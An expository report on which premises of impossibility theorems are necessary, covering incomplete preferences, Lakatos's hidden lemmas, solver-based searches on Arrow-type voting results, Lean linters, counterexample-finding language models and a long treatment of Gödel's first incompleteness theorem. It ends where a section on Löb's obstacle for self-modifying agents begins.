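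1. If y is better than x, then every option is better than x or worse than y. The options that are better than x or worse than y form an open set, and those that are at least as good as x or at most as good as y form a closed one. The two sets are the same, because an option that ties with x is worse than y, and one that ties with y is better than x. The set contains y, so it is the whole space.
2. If v and w are incomparable, no option is worse than both. The options worse than both form an open set, and those at most as good as both form a closed one. These are also the same set, because an option that tied with v and was at most as good as w would make v and w comparable. The set doesn't contain v, so it is empty. Similarly, no option is better than both.
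3. Suppose v and w are incomparable and y is better than x. By step 1, v is better than x or worse than y. If v is better than x, we apply step 1 to v and x, and find that w is better than x or worse than v. It can't be worse than v, so x is worse than both v and w, which contradicts step 2. The other case is the mirror image.

An agent with incomplete preferences must therefore violate at least one of the five premises. The examples below, put together for this report, show that such an agent can violate any one premise while satisfying the other four, and that an agent with complete preferences can satisfy all five. So incompleteness and the five premises form a minimal inconsistent set.

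| Condition given up | Options | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | Real numbers | The larger is better |
| Connectedness | Three isolated options | a is better than b, and c is incomparable to both |
| Transitivity | Real numbers | The larger is better if the gap is below 1; a gap of exactly 1 is a tie, and numbers further apart are incomparable |
| Non-triviality | Real numbers | No two different numbers are comparable |
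| Closedness | Points in the plane | A point is better if it is higher on both coordinates; otherwise different points are incomparable |
| Openness | Points in the plane | A point is at least as good if it is at least as high on both coordinates |

The last example is awkward because (1, 0) is better than (0, 0), but (1, −0.001) is incomparable to (0, 0). Khan and Uyanık cite a result by Georgios Gerasimou that when an agent has incomplete preferences and openness is the only premise to fail, some strict preference always turns into incomparability after an arbitrarily small change, as it does here.

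*The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) calls an assumption "hidden" in a theorem when the other assumptions already imply it. By its account, completeness is hidden in Gérard Debreu's theorem on when preferences have a continuous utility function, and in classic proofs that markets have an equilibrium, so dropping completeness from those theorems doesn't make them more general. Schmeidler avoided this problem in a 1969 theorem about markets whose traders have incomplete preferences by assuming openness but not closedness. According to the paper, if he had assumed both, his result would have followed directly from an earlier theorem about complete preferences. Some theorems about agents that might resist shutdown also assume completeness, so anyone who proposes to drop it there should say which of Schmeidler's premises they would also drop.

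### Lakatos on hidden lemmas

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how mathematicians discover premises that nobody had stated. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) imagines a class discussing the conjecture that for every polyhedron, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. In his proof, the teacher treats the polyhedron as hollow rubber, cuts out a face, stretches the rest flat, divides it into triangles, and removes these one at a time. The total stays at 1 until a single triangle is left, and counting the removed face brings it to 2.

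A picture frame made of four mitred bars has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, so V − E + F is 0 rather than the conjectured 2. It also violates a step of the proof, because it still can't be stretched flat after one face is removed. Lakatos calls such a counterexample both global, since it refutes the conjecture, and local, since it refutes a step. Once the step becomes a premise of the theorem, the frame shows that the theorem fails without that premise. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, stresses that examples like this can also point towards a more general formula that covers polyhedra with holes.

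Other counterexamples are global but not local, meaning that they refute the conclusion while satisfying every stated premise. The proof must then rely on a hidden lemma, which needs to be found and added to the theorem as a premise. For example, some voting rule satisfies all five of Arrow's conditions when the electorate is infinite, so the hidden lemma in his theorem is that the number of voters is finite.

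Currie retells one of Lakatos's historical cases. Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave a faulty proof that the limit of a convergent sequence of continuous functions is continuous. Niels Henrik Abel noticed that the series sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − … is an exception, since its sum jumps at x = π. He suggested restricting such theorems to power series, which was safe but excluded many functions for which Cauchy's claim is true. Philipp Seidel instead went back to the proof and found that it needs *uniform* convergence, meaning that the functions get close to the limit everywhere at once.

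Uniform convergence doesn't exactly separate the cases where the theorem holds from those where it fails, although Currie credits this method with doing that. For x strictly between 0 and 1, the functions x, x², x³ and so on converge to 0, which is continuous, but the convergence isn't uniform because each function takes values close to 1. Abel's series shows that Seidel's premise can't simply be dropped, but it can be weakened to require only that convergence be uniform near each point, as it is for these functions.

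## Finding minimal premise sets by computer

When a theorem concerns a small, fixed number of things, such as two voters and three options, a computer can test whether any given set of its premises can all be true at once. It can then find redundant premises and generate witnesses automatically. Extending these results from the small case to the general theorem is harder.

### Premises as true-or-false conditions

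A *satisfiability problem* is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition on a list is met. For example, the first section's theorem about relations, with asymmetry added as a premise, needs nine variables on three points, one for each ordered pair. The variable r₁₂ is true if 1 R 2, and the others follow the same pattern. The premises then become *clauses*, which are lists of statements where at least one must be true.

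| Premise | Clauses |
|---|---|
| Irreflexive | For every i: not rᵢᵢ |
| Asymmetric | For every i and j: not rᵢⱼ, or not rⱼᵢ |
| Transitive | For every i, j and k: not rᵢⱼ, or not rⱼₖ, or rᵢₖ |
| Serial | For every i: rᵢ₁, or rᵢ₂, or rᵢ₃ |

Choosing three points already makes the set finite and non-empty, so "finite" and "non-empty" are no longer on the list. A SAT solver is a program that either finds a setting that satisfies all the clauses or proves that there is none. If it finds a setting when the clauses for one premise are left out, that setting is a witness, since it specifies which points bear R to which.

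### Deleting one premise at a time

Computer scientists call a minimal inconsistent set a minimal unsatisfiable subset. The most common way to extract one, according to *Efficient MUS Enumeration of Horn Formulae with Applications to Axiom Pinpointing* (2015), is by deletion:

1. Start with premises that cannot all hold.
2. Remove one premise and ask the solver whether the rest can hold together.
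3. If they still can't, leave the premise out for good. If they can, put it back and save the setting that the solver found.
4. Repeat with the next premise until each has had one test.

Each premise needs to be tested only once. If the other premises can all hold without it, so can any subset of them, so later deletions can't make it redundant. For the same reason, each saved setting still satisfies every other premise on the final list, which shows that the premise tested is necessary.

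Here is a run on the three-point example, worked out for this report:

| Premise removed | Can the rest hold? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Irreflexive | No | Left out |
| Asymmetric | Yes: every point bears R to every point | Put back |
| Transitive | Yes: the three-point cycle | Put back |
| Serial | Yes: no point bears R to anything | Put back |

The run ends with asymmetry, transitivity and seriality. If we test asymmetry first, it drops out instead, and irreflexivity stays.

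The order of testing can also change how many premises are left. On two points, the order in the table leaves only asymmetry and seriality. Asymmetry prevents either point from bearing R to itself, so seriality would require each to bear R to the other, which asymmetry also rules out. Testing asymmetry first leaves irreflexivity, transitivity and seriality. None of these three is redundant, so a minimal set need not be the smallest one.

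One run finds only one minimal set, so it doesn't show every way to escape the impossibility. For that we need the minimal correction subsets, which *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) defines as sets of conditions whose removal makes the rest consistent, with nothing removed needlessly. The three-point example has three: transitivity alone, seriality alone, and irreflexivity together with asymmetry.

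### Arrow's theorem and other voting results

Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow’s and other impossibility theorems*, applied a solver to Arrow's theorem for two voters, three options and no ties. Each voter has six possible rankings, which gives 36 combinations of votes and 6³⁶ (about 10²⁸) possible rules, too many to list. Their formula had 35,973 variables and 106,354 clauses, and the solver showed in less than a second that it could not be satisfied. A second program built rules piece by piece and backtracked whenever one broke a condition. It found exactly two rules that satisfy Weak Pareto and Independence, and each copies one voter.

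They then dropped Weak Pareto and found that only 94 rules satisfy Independence. Two are the dictatorships, two always return the reverse of one voter's ranking, and six return the same ranking whatever the votes. The other 84 switch between two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring options. There are six such pairs of rankings, and for each pair there are 14 non-constant ways for two votes to settle the order of the two options. A single witness would have been enough to show that Weak Pareto is necessary, but the full list also shows that, at this size, giving it up gains almost nothing.

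Geist and Peters, in *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory*, show how to turn a solver's answer into a proof that people can read. Their example has three voters and three candidates, and two main premises. A candidate whom a majority ranks first must win, and the rule must be *strategyproof*, meaning that no voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. The formula has 648 variables and 12,048 clauses, but the minimal set that they extracted mentions only five of the 216 combinations of votes. It gives this proof:

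- Suppose the votes are ABC, BCA and CAB. If A won, voter 2 could report CAB, which would give C a majority, and voter 2 prefers C to A. If C won, voter 1 could report BAC and get B, whom voter 1 prefers to C. So B must win.
- Now suppose the votes are ABC, BAC and CAB. If B won, voter 3 could report ABC and get A, whom voter 3 prefers to B. If A or C won, voter 2 could report BCA, which leads back to the first case and a win for B, voter 2's favourite. So nobody can win.

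Geist and Peters report a minimal set of nine clauses, but the proof seems to need ten, because voter 2's last misreport has to rule out both A and C as winners. None of the ten comes from the requirement that there be at most one winner, so that requirement is redundant. The redundancy depends on how the formula defines strategyproofness. A misreport must never elect anyone whom the voter prefers to even one of the truthful winners, which is a strong condition for a rule that allows ties. With a weaker definition, the requirement of at most one winner might be necessary.

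One premise can supply thousands of clauses, so a minimal set of clauses is not the same as a minimal set of premises. Testing a premise requires removing all its clauses at once, which some extraction programs can do if the user groups the clauses by premise.

### Searching a million combinations

Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, ran the whole process without choosing a theorem first. They studied how an agent that ranks single objects should rank sets of objects when it will receive one member of the set but doesn't know which. They tested all of the roughly one million combinations of 20 axioms from the literature for up to eight objects.

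Testing every combination separately, at one second per test, would have taken about 100 days. The search took about one day because each result also settles many other cases. An inconsistent set stays inconsistent when axioms are added, and a consistent set stays consistent when axioms are removed. The search found 312,432 inconsistent combinations, of which 84 are minimal.

One of the 84 bears on a published mistake. In 2000, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu claimed that four axioms pick out one particular ranking of sets. Arlegi pointed out in 2003 that this ranking violates one of the axioms. The search established that no transitive ranking satisfies all four once there are four objects. Call the objects 1 to 4, from best to worst:

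- *Simple uncertainty aversion* prefers a middling object for certain to a gamble between a better and a worse one, so {2} is better than {1, 3}.
- *Independence* requires that if one set is better than another, it is still at least as good after the same new object joins both. Adding 4 makes {2, 4} at least as good as {1, 3, 4}.
- *Simple dominance* makes {3, 4} better than {4}. Adding 1 to both makes {1, 3, 4} at least as good as {1, 4}.
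- *Simple top monotonicity* says that improving the better member of a pair improves the pair, so {1, 4} is better than {2, 4}.

By transitivity, the last two steps make {1, 3, 4} better than {2, 4}, which contradicts the second.

Geist and Endriss give a computer-built witness for each of the four axioms. In one witness, the agent always prefers a smaller set to a larger one, which violates simple dominance. The 20 axioms in the search also included the background assumptions of transitivity, completeness and reflexivity. The theorem requires transitivity but not completeness or reflexivity, so it also covers agents that can't compare some of the sets.

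### From small cases to all cases

A solver's answer holds only for the size it tested. For example, no relation on two points is both asymmetric and serial, but the three-point cycle is both. A general theorem therefore needs an *induction step*, an argument that any larger example would yield a smaller one, so ruling out small examples also rules out larger ones.

Tang and Lin proved two such steps for Arrow's theorem. The first turns a rule into one with one fewer option by putting an option at the bottom of every ranking and ignoring it. The second turns a rule into one with one fewer voter by making one voter copy another. The smaller rule clearly still satisfies Weak Pareto and Independence. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that, for some choice of option or voters, the smaller rule has no dictator.

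Geist and Endriss replaced such separate arguments with one theorem for their whole subject. It covers every axiom that asserts the existence of an object only within a set it has already mentioned. Rankings that satisfy such axioms still satisfy them after we remove some of the objects. Seriality, which says that every point bears R to some point, is not of this kind. When we cut the three-point cycle down to two, the point that another bears R to may be the one we removed.

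Not every impossibility has an induction step. Geist and Peters mention that one might hold only for an odd number of voters.

Witnesses need the same care, because under Geist and Endriss's theorem they carry over only to smaller sizes. One of their impossibilities, for four or more objects, includes the axiom that adding an object worse than everything in a set makes the set worse. A four-object witness satisfies the other axioms, so the theorem needs this one. With five or more objects, the other axioms conflict by themselves, so the axiom would be redundant in a theorem that started at five. Proving a premise necessary at every size requires a witness for every size, such as the rule that copies voter 1.

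Solvers can also determine how far a premise about size can be weakened. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four candidates and 25 voters, no rule can both always elect a candidate who beats each of the others by a majority and ensure that nobody is worse off for having voted. Geist and Peters describe 2017 work in which Brandt and colleagues proved that the impossibility already holds with 12 voters. They also found a rule that meets both conditions with up to 11 voters, so the premise "at least 12 voters" cannot be weakened to "at least 11".

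With 12 voters there are more than 10¹⁶ combinations of votes, so the search began with an extra premise that the rule may consider only the size of the majority between each pair of candidates. The resulting proof used ten of the 24 possible rankings. The solver still found a contradiction without the extra premise when only those ten rankings were allowed.

### What proof assistants detect

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean is one of the most widely used, and its main library, mathlib, runs automatic checks called linters on new contributions. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis, 2020) describes a linter that looks for unused arguments, which in Lean include a theorem's premises. It checks whether each argument appears in a later argument, the statement or the proof.

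Any premise the linter flags is redundant, but the linter can miss a redundant premise if the proof happens to use it. For example, asymmetry is redundant in the relation theorem, but the linter won't flag it in a proof that uses it.

The result also depends on how the author bundles the premises. Agnew (2022), in *checking a proof uses all its assumptions*, asked Lean users about a theorem on groups whose proof never uses inverses. The theorem therefore holds for monoids, which need not have inverses. If "G is a group" is a single argument that also supplies the multiplication, the linter treats the whole argument as used and does not flag the inverses as unnecessary.

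Another linter checks for premises that can be weakened. Some theorems assume that a type has a designated element when they only need the type to be non-empty, and the linter flags many of these cases. Lean allows empty types, so non-emptiness has to be an explicit premise.

The proof assistant Isabelle has a command that looks for unnecessary assumptions by using random and systematic testing to search for counterexamples. It reports assumptions as "potentially superfluous", where "potentially" is needed because a failed search doesn't prove an assumption redundant.

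### Language models that look for witnesses

Solvers and testing tools work best on small finite cases. For theorems about continuous functions or infinite groups, someone has to think of the witness, and researchers have begun to train language models to find witnesses.

In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) started from 321,929 theorems with Lean proofs. They first deleted premises that the proofs never used. Then they dropped one of the remaining premises at a time and asked for an object that satisfies the others but not the conclusion. This produced 575,039 problems, some of which may have no solution because the dropped premise was redundant.

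One model proposes a counterexample to the theorem with a premise dropped, and a second writes the Lean proof. Because the original theorem is true, any counterexample must violate the dropped premise, so the training gives partial credit for proving that it does. On problems held back from training, the models found a verified counterexample within nine attempts about 54% of the time, compared with 47% without the partial credit. So at least about half of the dropped premises in that sample were necessary. The others may be redundant, or their counterexamples may have been too hard to find.

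On 1,058 problems from textbooks of counterexamples, the trained models solved 222 at the first attempt, and the best of the other systems solved 127. The trained models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the comparison systems date from 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little from these figures about what the strongest current models can do.

The proof-writing model sometimes used something other than the proposed counterexample. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026), which concerns errors in compilers, avoids this problem by having the language model supply only concrete numbers. A fixed program builds the proof from them, and if Lean rejects the proof, the error messages go back to the model for another attempt.

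Current provers can also attempt a disproof when a proof fails. The instructions in *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) forbid the model to conclude that a statement is false merely because it is hard to prove. The model must give a concrete counterexample or a proof of the negation, and Lean must accept it. If someone deletes a premise from a theorem and submits the rest to such a prover, a proof shows that the premise is redundant and a disproof shows that it is necessary, but the prover may find neither.

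AI-written proofs may also make redundant premises harder to spot. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, examined 96 projects from OpenAI's library of formal mathematics and found that 40% of the proofs are larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. If a proof uses a premise only to establish an unneeded claim, the premise still appears in the proof, so Lean's linter won't flag it. *AI4SLT* (2026), a formalisation of statistical learning theory, uses a language-model agent to find and delete such claims. Running this kind of clean-up first would let the linter flag premises used only to establish those claims.

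## Which premises of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem are necessary

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, is an impossibility theorem about formal theories. A *theory* here is a set of axioms together with every sentence that follows from them in first-order logic. The theory *proves* a sentence if the sentence follows from its axioms, and *refutes* it if the negation does. In its modern form, the theorem is that no theory meets all four of these conditions:

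- *Consistency.* The theory never proves both a sentence and its negation.
- *Effective axiomatisation.* A program can decide which sentences are axioms.
- *Enough arithmetic.* The theory proves the seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic, known as Q. These are elementary facts about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, such as x + 0 = x.
- *Completeness.* The theory proves or refutes every sentence in its language.

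### A proof through undecidability

A theory is *decidable* if a program can determine, for every sentence, whether the theory proves it. The theorem follows from two facts about decidability.

A theory is decidable if it is consistent, effectively axiomatised and complete. To decide whether a sentence is provable, a program can generate all proofs from the axioms, one after another, until it reaches a proof of the sentence or of its negation. The search always ends because completeness guarantees that one of these proofs exists, and its result settles the question because consistency rules out the other.

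The second is that no consistent theory containing Q is decidable. Cheng (2019), in *Finding the limit of incompleteness I*, credits this to Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson. Q is strong enough to check computations. If a program can test whether numbers have some property, there is a formula F such that Q proves F(n) for every n with the property and refutes F(n) for every n without it. Now suppose a theory T contains Q and is decidable:

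1. Number the formulas with one variable F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. Consider the property that n has when T does not prove Fₙ(n).
2. Since T is decidable, a program can test for this property, so some formula on the list, say Fₖ, expresses it in the way just described.
3. If k has the property, T proves Fₖ(k). But then k lacks the property, which is a contradiction.
4. So k lacks the property, which means that T proves Fₖ(k). Because k lacks it, T also refutes Fₖ(k). T is therefore inconsistent.

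### A witness for each condition

This proof uses all four conditions, but only witnesses can show that the theorem needs them.

| Condition dropped | Witness | Why the other three hold |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Q with the extra axiom 0 = 1 | It proves every sentence |
| Effective axiomatisation | True arithmetic, whose axioms are all the sentences true of the natural numbers | Every sentence is either true or false |
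| Enough arithmetic | Presburger arithmetic, the true sentences that mention addition but not multiplication | A program can decide which ones are true |
| Completeness | Peano arithmetic (PA), which adds the principle of induction to Q | Its axioms are true, and a program can recognise them |

People often drop the second condition by accident. Salehi and Seraji (2015) write in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories* that one of the most misleading ways to state the theorem is to say that every theory that contains PA and has only true axioms is incomplete. True arithmetic is a counterexample, and they note that students often bring it up.

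*Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Hetzl, 2026) gives a procedure for Presburger arithmetic that removes "for all" and "there is" from a sentence one at a time. For example, "there is an x with x + x = y" becomes "y is even". The result is a claim about particular numbers, which a program can check, so the true sentences can serve as the axioms.

The theorem's framework also assumes that proofs are finite. Suppose we add to Q a rule that lets us infer "every number satisfies F" from the infinitely many premises F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. By a standard argument, the resulting theory is consistent and complete. Q already proves every true equation between particular numbers and refutes every false one. The new rule lets us prove each true "for all" sentence once we have proved its instances, so we can prove every true sentence by working up from simple sentences to complex ones. The rule never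 leads from truths to a falsehood, so no false sentence has a proof. All four conditions hold, but nobody could write down or check the proofs that use the new rule.

### Dropping one axiom of Q

Presburger arithmetic omits multiplication, so it doesn't show whether the theorem needs every axiom of Q. Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson proved that the theorem does need them all. If we delete any one axiom, the other six can be extended to a theory that is consistent, complete and decidable.

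The following examples were worked out for this report. Each describes a structure, and the witness is the set of all sentences true in that structure. Sx means the number after x.

| Axiom dropped | Structure in which the other six hold |
|---|---|
| If Sx = Sy, then x = y | The numbers 0 and 1, with S0 = S1 = 1; a sum is the larger number and a product is the smaller |
| Sx is never 0 | The number 0 alone, with S0 = 0 |
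| Every number except 0 is Sy for some y | The non-negative real numbers, with Sx = x + 1 |
| x + 0 = x | The natural numbers, where x + y is y, and x · y is x unless y is 0, when it is 0 |
| x + Sy = S(x + y) | The natural numbers, where x + y is x and every product is 0 |
| x · 0 = 0 | The natural numbers and ∞, where S∞ = ∞, any sum with ∞ in it is ∞, and every product is ∞ |
| x · Sy = (x · y) + x | The natural numbers with ordinary addition, where every product is 0 |

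Any set of this kind is consistent and complete, and a program can decide each of these seven. The first two structures are finite. Tarski's decision procedure for the real numbers handles the third, and the procedure for Presburger arithmetic handles the rest, because addition is enough to define their operations. (For the structure with ∞, 0 can stand for ∞ and n + 1 for n.) If we count Q's axioms separately, the theorem has ten conditions, and they therefore form a minimal inconsistent set.

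Pakhomov, Murwanashyaka and Visser (2022) point out in *There are no minimal essentially undecidable Theories* that Q's minimality depends on how its axioms are written. If we join its seven axioms with "and", Q has a single axiom, which is trivially necessary. If we require the laws of addition and multiplication to hold only for numbers with Sx ≠ x, we get a weaker theory that still suffices for the theorem.

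Logicians still do this kind of analysis. *Weak essentially undecidable theories of hereditarily finite multisets* (2026) examines a theory with nine axioms and gives a decidable witness for each of five. It treats three others as fixing the subject matter and shows that the last adds nothing that would need a witness.

### Axioms that only an oracle can recognise

True arithmetic is an extreme example of a theory that isn't effectively axiomatised. Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of true arithmetical sentences, so this example doesn't show what happens if we weaken effective axiomatisation only slightly.

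A closer witness uses the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. No program can solve it, but suppose we had an oracle that could. We start with the axioms of PA and go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order. For each one, we ask the oracle whether adding it to the axioms so far would produce a contradiction. The oracle can answer because a program that searches for a contradiction stops exactly when there is one. If there is none, we add the sentence. Otherwise, we add its negation.

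The resulting theory is complete because we add either each sentence or its negation. It is consistent because we add a negation only when it already follows from the earlier axioms. Hetzl describes the construction. Kikuchi and Kurahashi's *Generalizations of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems for Σn-Definable Theories of Arithmetic* (2017) cites the existence of such a theory as the reason the theorem does not extend even one level beyond what programs can do.

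Salehi and Seraji show that the axioms of such a theory can be rewritten so that a program can list every sentence that is *not* an axiom. Effective axiomatisation is therefore tight relative to the weaker condition that a program can list the non-axioms. It isn't tight relative to the condition that a program can list the axioms, because William Craig's trick turns such a list into axioms that a program can recognise. The trick replaces the axiom φ in position k with "φ and k = k". To check whether a sentence is one of the new axioms, the program reads k from the sentence and compares φ with the entry in position k on the original list.

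### Theories that make fewer mistakes

The theory built with the oracle is complete but proves false statements about programs. Robert Jeroslow's 1975 work implies that there is a true sentence of the form "this program never halts" that the theory does not prove. Since the theory is complete, it must prove that this program halts.

Logicians sort sentences into levels, which let us describe what happens when we forbid such errors. A Σ₁ sentence, such as "this program halts", can be put in the form "some number passes this test", where a program can carry out the test. A Σ₂ sentence has the form "there is some x for which every y passes this test", and each higher level adds one more alternation of "some" and "every". Formulas that define sets of axioms have the same levels. A Σ₁ formula defines the axioms of any effectively axiomatised theory, up to rewriting, and a Σ₂ formula defines those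 of the theory built with the oracle. A theory is Σₙ-*sound* if every Σₙ sentence that it proves is true.

Kikuchi and Kurahashi, and Salehi and Seraji, prove that a theory with Σₙ₊₁ axioms is incomplete if it contains enough arithmetic and is Σₙ-sound. Both pairs also show that this is the best possible result of its kind.

| What the theory must get right | Level of axioms that guarantees incompleteness | Level at which a complete theory exists |
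|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | Σ₁ | Σ₂ |
| It is Σ₁-sound | Σ₂ | Σ₃ |
| It is Σ₂-sound | Σ₃ | Σ₄ |
| Everything it proves is true | Every level | None; only true arithmetic is complete |

The second row shows how the proof works. Suppose a theory is Σ₁-sound and has Σ₂ axioms. We add every true sentence of the form "this program never halts". The theory stays consistent, since otherwise the original theory would prove the false Σ₁ sentence that at least one of these programs halts. The larger theory settles every question about halting, and a program with a halting oracle can list its axioms. The usual proof of incompleteness then works with oracle programs in place of ordinary ones.

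The abstract of *A note on the first incompleteness theorem* (Ishii, 2003) claims that every extension of Q with Σ₂ axioms is incomplete, without mentioning consistency or soundness. An inconsistent theory is a counterexample to the claim as worded, and the theory built with the oracle is a counterexample even if we add consistency. The claim becomes true if we add Σ₁-soundness. Salehi and Seraji found the mistake in a step of the proof that takes a sufficiently large number, although a condition must also hold for all smaller numbers. They call the existence of a complete theory with Σ₂ axioms almost a classical fact and cite a handbook chapter from 1977, so a counterexample was already in print when Ishii's paper appeared.

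### From ω-consistency to consistency

Gödel assumed that the theory is *ω-consistent*, which is stronger than assuming it is consistent. A theory is ω-consistent if there is no formula F for which it proves "some number satisfies F" and also refutes F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. Gödel's argument needs an assumption of this kind, though *Incompleteness of boundedly axiomatizable theories* (2023) describes it as a "technical hypothesis".

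Gödel coded proofs as numbers and, for a theory T, constructed a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "T does not prove G". If T proved G, the proof could be checked within T, so T would also prove "T proves G", which amounts to ¬G. A consistent T therefore doesn't prove G. If T proved ¬G, it would also prove that some number codes a proof of G. But since T doesn't prove G, no number does, and T proves this for each number separately. Consistency doesn't rule out this combination, because no finite proof derives a contradiction from these results, but ω-consistency does.

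J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by using a different sentence. Call a proof of a sentence's negation a refutation of it. Rosser's sentence, ρ, is equivalent in T to "for every proof of ρ there is a refutation of ρ with a smaller code". Suppose T is consistent:

- If T proved ρ, by a proof with code p, there would be no refutation with a code below p. T could check these finitely many numbers, so it would prove that ρ has a proof with no smaller refutation. That amounts to ¬ρ, so T would be inconsistent.
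- If T refuted ρ, by a refutation with code r, no number up to r would code a proof of ρ. T could check this too. Q proves that every number is either at most r or at least r + 1, so T would prove that any proof of ρ has a code above r and hence a smaller refutation. That amounts to ρ, so T would again be inconsistent.

Deleting ω-consistency makes the theorem false, because inconsistent theories are complete. The premise is therefore necessary in Gödel's version, but it can be weakened to consistency.

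Showing that Gödel's own sentence is undecidable still requires more than consistency. Let D be PA with the additional axiom "PA is inconsistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove its own consistency, so D is consistent. But D isn't ω-consistent, because it proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction from PA and also proves of each particular number that the number doesn't code one.

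Since D contains PA, it also proves that D is inconsistent. Hetzl shows that a theory of this kind proves that its Gödel sentence is equivalent to its own consistency, so D refutes its Gödel sentence. D is still incomplete, since it neither proves nor refutes its Rosser sentence. Consistency is enough if the conclusion is only that T leaves some sentence undecided, but not if the conclusion is that T leaves G undecided.

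According to *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption* (2022), T leaves G undecided exactly when T remains consistent after we add the statement that T is consistent. Gödel had already mentioned that this condition is sufficient. The result follows from the equivalence above, since T refutes G exactly when it refutes its own consistency.

### How little arithmetic is enough

Q is so weak that it cannot prove that x + y = y + x. Hetzl shows this by adding two objects, a and b, to the natural numbers so that all of Q's axioms are still true but a + b = a and b + a = b. Even weaker theories are enough for the theorem.

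To compare theories in different languages, logicians use *interpretation*. One theory interprets another if it proves all of the other's axioms after some translation of their vocabulary. For example, set theory interprets Q once we represent numbers as sets. A theory is weaker than another if the other interprets it but it does not interpret the other. Here, a consistent, effectively axiomatised theory is *sufficient* if every consistent, effectively axiomatised theory that interprets it is incomplete. Cheng shows that this is equivalent to being *essentially undecidable*, meaning that the theory has no consistent, decidable extension. One half of the proof uses a fact that Salehi (2014) also states: every consistent, decidable theory has a consistent, complete and decidable extension. This holds because a program can carry out the earlier construction without an oracle when the theory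 is decidable.

Robinson's theory R has no general laws of addition or multiplication, only infinitely many facts about particular numbers:

- the correct sums and products, such as 2 + 3 = 5;
- the fact that different numerals stand for different numbers;
- for each n, the facts that only 0, 1, …, n are at most n, and that everything is either at most n or at least n.

The theory R is sufficient for the theorem, and it is weaker than Q because it does not interpret Q. If it did, finitely many of R's axioms would be enough to interpret Q, since Q has only seven axioms. But any finite set of R's axioms has a finite model, which would then give a finite model of Q, and Q has no finite models.

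Even R contains more than the theorem needs. Cheng describes a version without addition. It keeps the facts about products and distinct numerals, together with the statement, for each n, that the numbers at most n are exactly 0, 1, …, n. All three groups are necessary:

- Without the products, we can take the natural numbers and let x · y mean x + y.
- Without the distinctness of numerals, a single object satisfies the rest.
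- Without the statements about order, we can use the real numbers.

The choice of vocabulary can also decide whether a theory is sufficient. Suppose we delete from R only the axioms that everything is at most n or at least n. If "at most" is a basic symbol, the remaining theory is not sufficient, because it is true of the real numbers when "at most" is interpreted as a relation that never holds. But if "x is at most y" abbreviates "some z added to x gives y", the remaining theory is sufficient.

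Cheng goes further, with a sufficient theory that has neither addition nor multiplication. Let A be the set of programs that output 0 when run on their own code number, and B the set of those that output 1. No program that always answers "yes" or "no" can answer "yes" for everything in A and "no" for everything in B. If one could, we could write a second program that runs this program on its input, then outputs 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". When run on its own code number, the second program would be in B if the answer was "yes" and in A if it was "no", so the answer would be wrong either way.

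The theory has a name for each number and axioms stating that the numbers are all different. It also has a predicate P, with the axiom P(n) for each n in A and ¬P(n) for each n in B. If a consistent, effectively axiomatised extension proved or refuted P(n) for every n, a program could separate A from B by searching the extension's proofs, which no program can do. So every such extension leaves some P(n) undecided. Cheng uses work by Emil Jeřábek to show that this theory is weaker than R.

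### Why no weakest theory exists

Pakhomov and colleagues prove that for every sufficient theory there is a weaker one that is also sufficient. Their proof is short for theories with finitely many axioms.

1. From two sufficient theories U and V we can form a third, whose axioms say that U's axioms hold if some new statement is true and V's hold if it is false. Both U and V interpret this theory, and it is still sufficient. So if nothing sufficient were weaker than U, the combined theory would have to interpret U, and therefore V would too. Every sufficient theory would then interpret U.
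2. Suppose such a U exists. For each program, write a finite theory that describes an initial stretch of the natural numbers, possibly a finite one, in which the program halts.
3. If the program does halt, this theory has a finite model. It then can't interpret U, because the true sentences about a finite model form a complete, decidable theory.
4. If the program never halts, any model must extend beyond all the ordinary numbers. The theory then contains R, so it is either sufficient or inconsistent, and in both cases it interprets U.
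5. A program can search for interpretations of U, since there are only finitely many axioms to translate and prove. It could therefore list every program that never halts, and this would solve the halting problem.

A longer argument covers theories with infinitely many axioms. Cheng proves a similar result for a different ordering, which compares theories by how hard it is to compute what they prove.

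Presburger arithmetic shows that the theorem needs its arithmetical premise, but there is no weakest theory to put in that premise. Requiring only that the theory interpret some sufficient theory would restate the conclusion. The deletion procedure from the previous section always ends with a minimal set because it removes whole premises from a finite list. Weakening a premise may not end with a weakest version, so a premise can be necessary without having one.

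## Self-trust: which premises produce Löb's obstacle

An agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor has to decide whether to trust the result. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for agents that take an action only after proving it safe. They wanted to know when such agents *tile*. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say in *Understanding Trust* that a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them over time.

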